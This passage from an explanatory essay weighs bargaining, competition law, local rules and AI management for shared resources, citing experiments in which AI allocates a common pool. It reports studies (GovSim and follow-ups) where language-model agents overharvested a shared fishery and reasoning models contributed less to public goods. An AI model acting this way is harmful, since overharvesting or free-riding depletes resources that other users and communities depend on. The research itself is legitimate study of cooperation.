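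Bargaining in other industries shows that results depend heavily on the other side's alternatives. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios had few alternatives because the union covered most of the writers they could hire. In the same year, Canada passed a law to make Google and Meta pay for news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on its Canadian services instead. The block reduced publishers' readership but removed little that Meta's users could not replace.

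### AI as the manager

AI could also help manage shared resources. Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in an experiment published in 2025. In each round, a rule divided money from a common pool among four players, who each chose how much to return. Returned money grew, but the pool ran out if players kept too much. If returned money grew by 40 per cent, for example, players would have to return about 71 per cent of what they received to keep the pool from shrinking.

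The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then trained an allocation policy on these imitations by trial and error to maximize the players' total earnings, and tested it on real people. The learned policy sustained the pool better and produced higher earnings than equal division or a rule that rewarded people in proportion to what they returned. It was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily gave less to people who kept too much. Players' gains were also roughly equal.

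Koster and colleagues then studied the policy and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. The rule worked about as well, and players preferred it. This is perhaps the most useful result, because a fishing community could adopt such a rule without letting an AI system run the fishery. However, the policy had exact data on what each player had kept, whereas fishers can hide part of their catch.

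GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead made AI agents the users. In one version, five language-model agents could talk to one another and fished in a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they left doubled each month, up to that limit, so each agent could take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on fishing, grazing and pollution, and even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of trials. Agents did better when they could communicate, or when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

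Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated the main tests in 2025 and confirmed that larger models did better. In mixed groups, stronger models could also lead weaker ones to cooperate. But greater ability does not guarantee cooperation. In another 2025 study, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length often contributed less to a public good than some models without that training. All these models are much weaker than today's best, so the success rates are out of date.

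Whoever uses AI to manage a resource still has to choose the AI's objective. Suppose one policy gives four fishers 100, 100, 100 and 0, and another gives them 70 each. An AI system that maximises total earnings will choose the first, because 300 is more than 280. A majority vote would choose it too, so the fourth fisher would get nothing under either method. In 2022, Koster and colleagues trained an earlier system to propose policies that would win players' votes, so researchers in the same group have already used two different objectives.

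The company that supplies the system might also change it later. Users would be safer with a published rule, a right to appeal to a person and the power to return to the old rule. Without these, an AI manager could protect the fish and still take decisions away from local people, as a distant ministry does.

### Which approach suits which resource?

A fishery needs a limit on the total catch. Breaking up a dominant user would not provide one, since competing users in the harvest model take more than a sole controller does. Local users are often well placed to set the rules for inshore fishing and monitor compliance, with a state to keep outsiders away. For fish that cross borders, governments also have to agree on each country's share.

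Households on a power grid that crosses state lines would gain more from a say in how the operator divides costs than from competition between data centre owners. Long-term contracts like Virginia's can make large users pay for new power lines.

Orbit has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol. Few countries can launch satellites, and outsiders can track what they put in orbit. Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated in 2020 that an international fee on satellites could more than quadruple the long-run value of the satellite industry, because operators would launch fewer satellites and have fewer collisions. The fee would rise to about $235,000 a year per satellite by 2040. But the countries with the most satellites would have to charge their own companies, and a country that refused might attract those companies' business.

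Limiting the use of public knowledge would only do harm, but the people who produce it need money, and the websites that host it need protection from overload. Public funding suits material that everyone should be able to read, while collective bargaining suits material that its owners can withhold. But if a bargaining group puts too much behind a paywall, it will shrink the supply of public knowledge it set out to protect.

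The main problem with compute is that a few owners can decide who gets access. Competition law can make it easier for customers to leave those owners, and public compute can serve people who cannot pay. In a shortage, small customers benefit more from a rule that owners must serve everyone on published terms, like the rules governments imposed on railways. Somebody would still have to decide whether a hospital should get compute before a company training a model, and an elected government has a better claim to make that choice than the owner of the chips.
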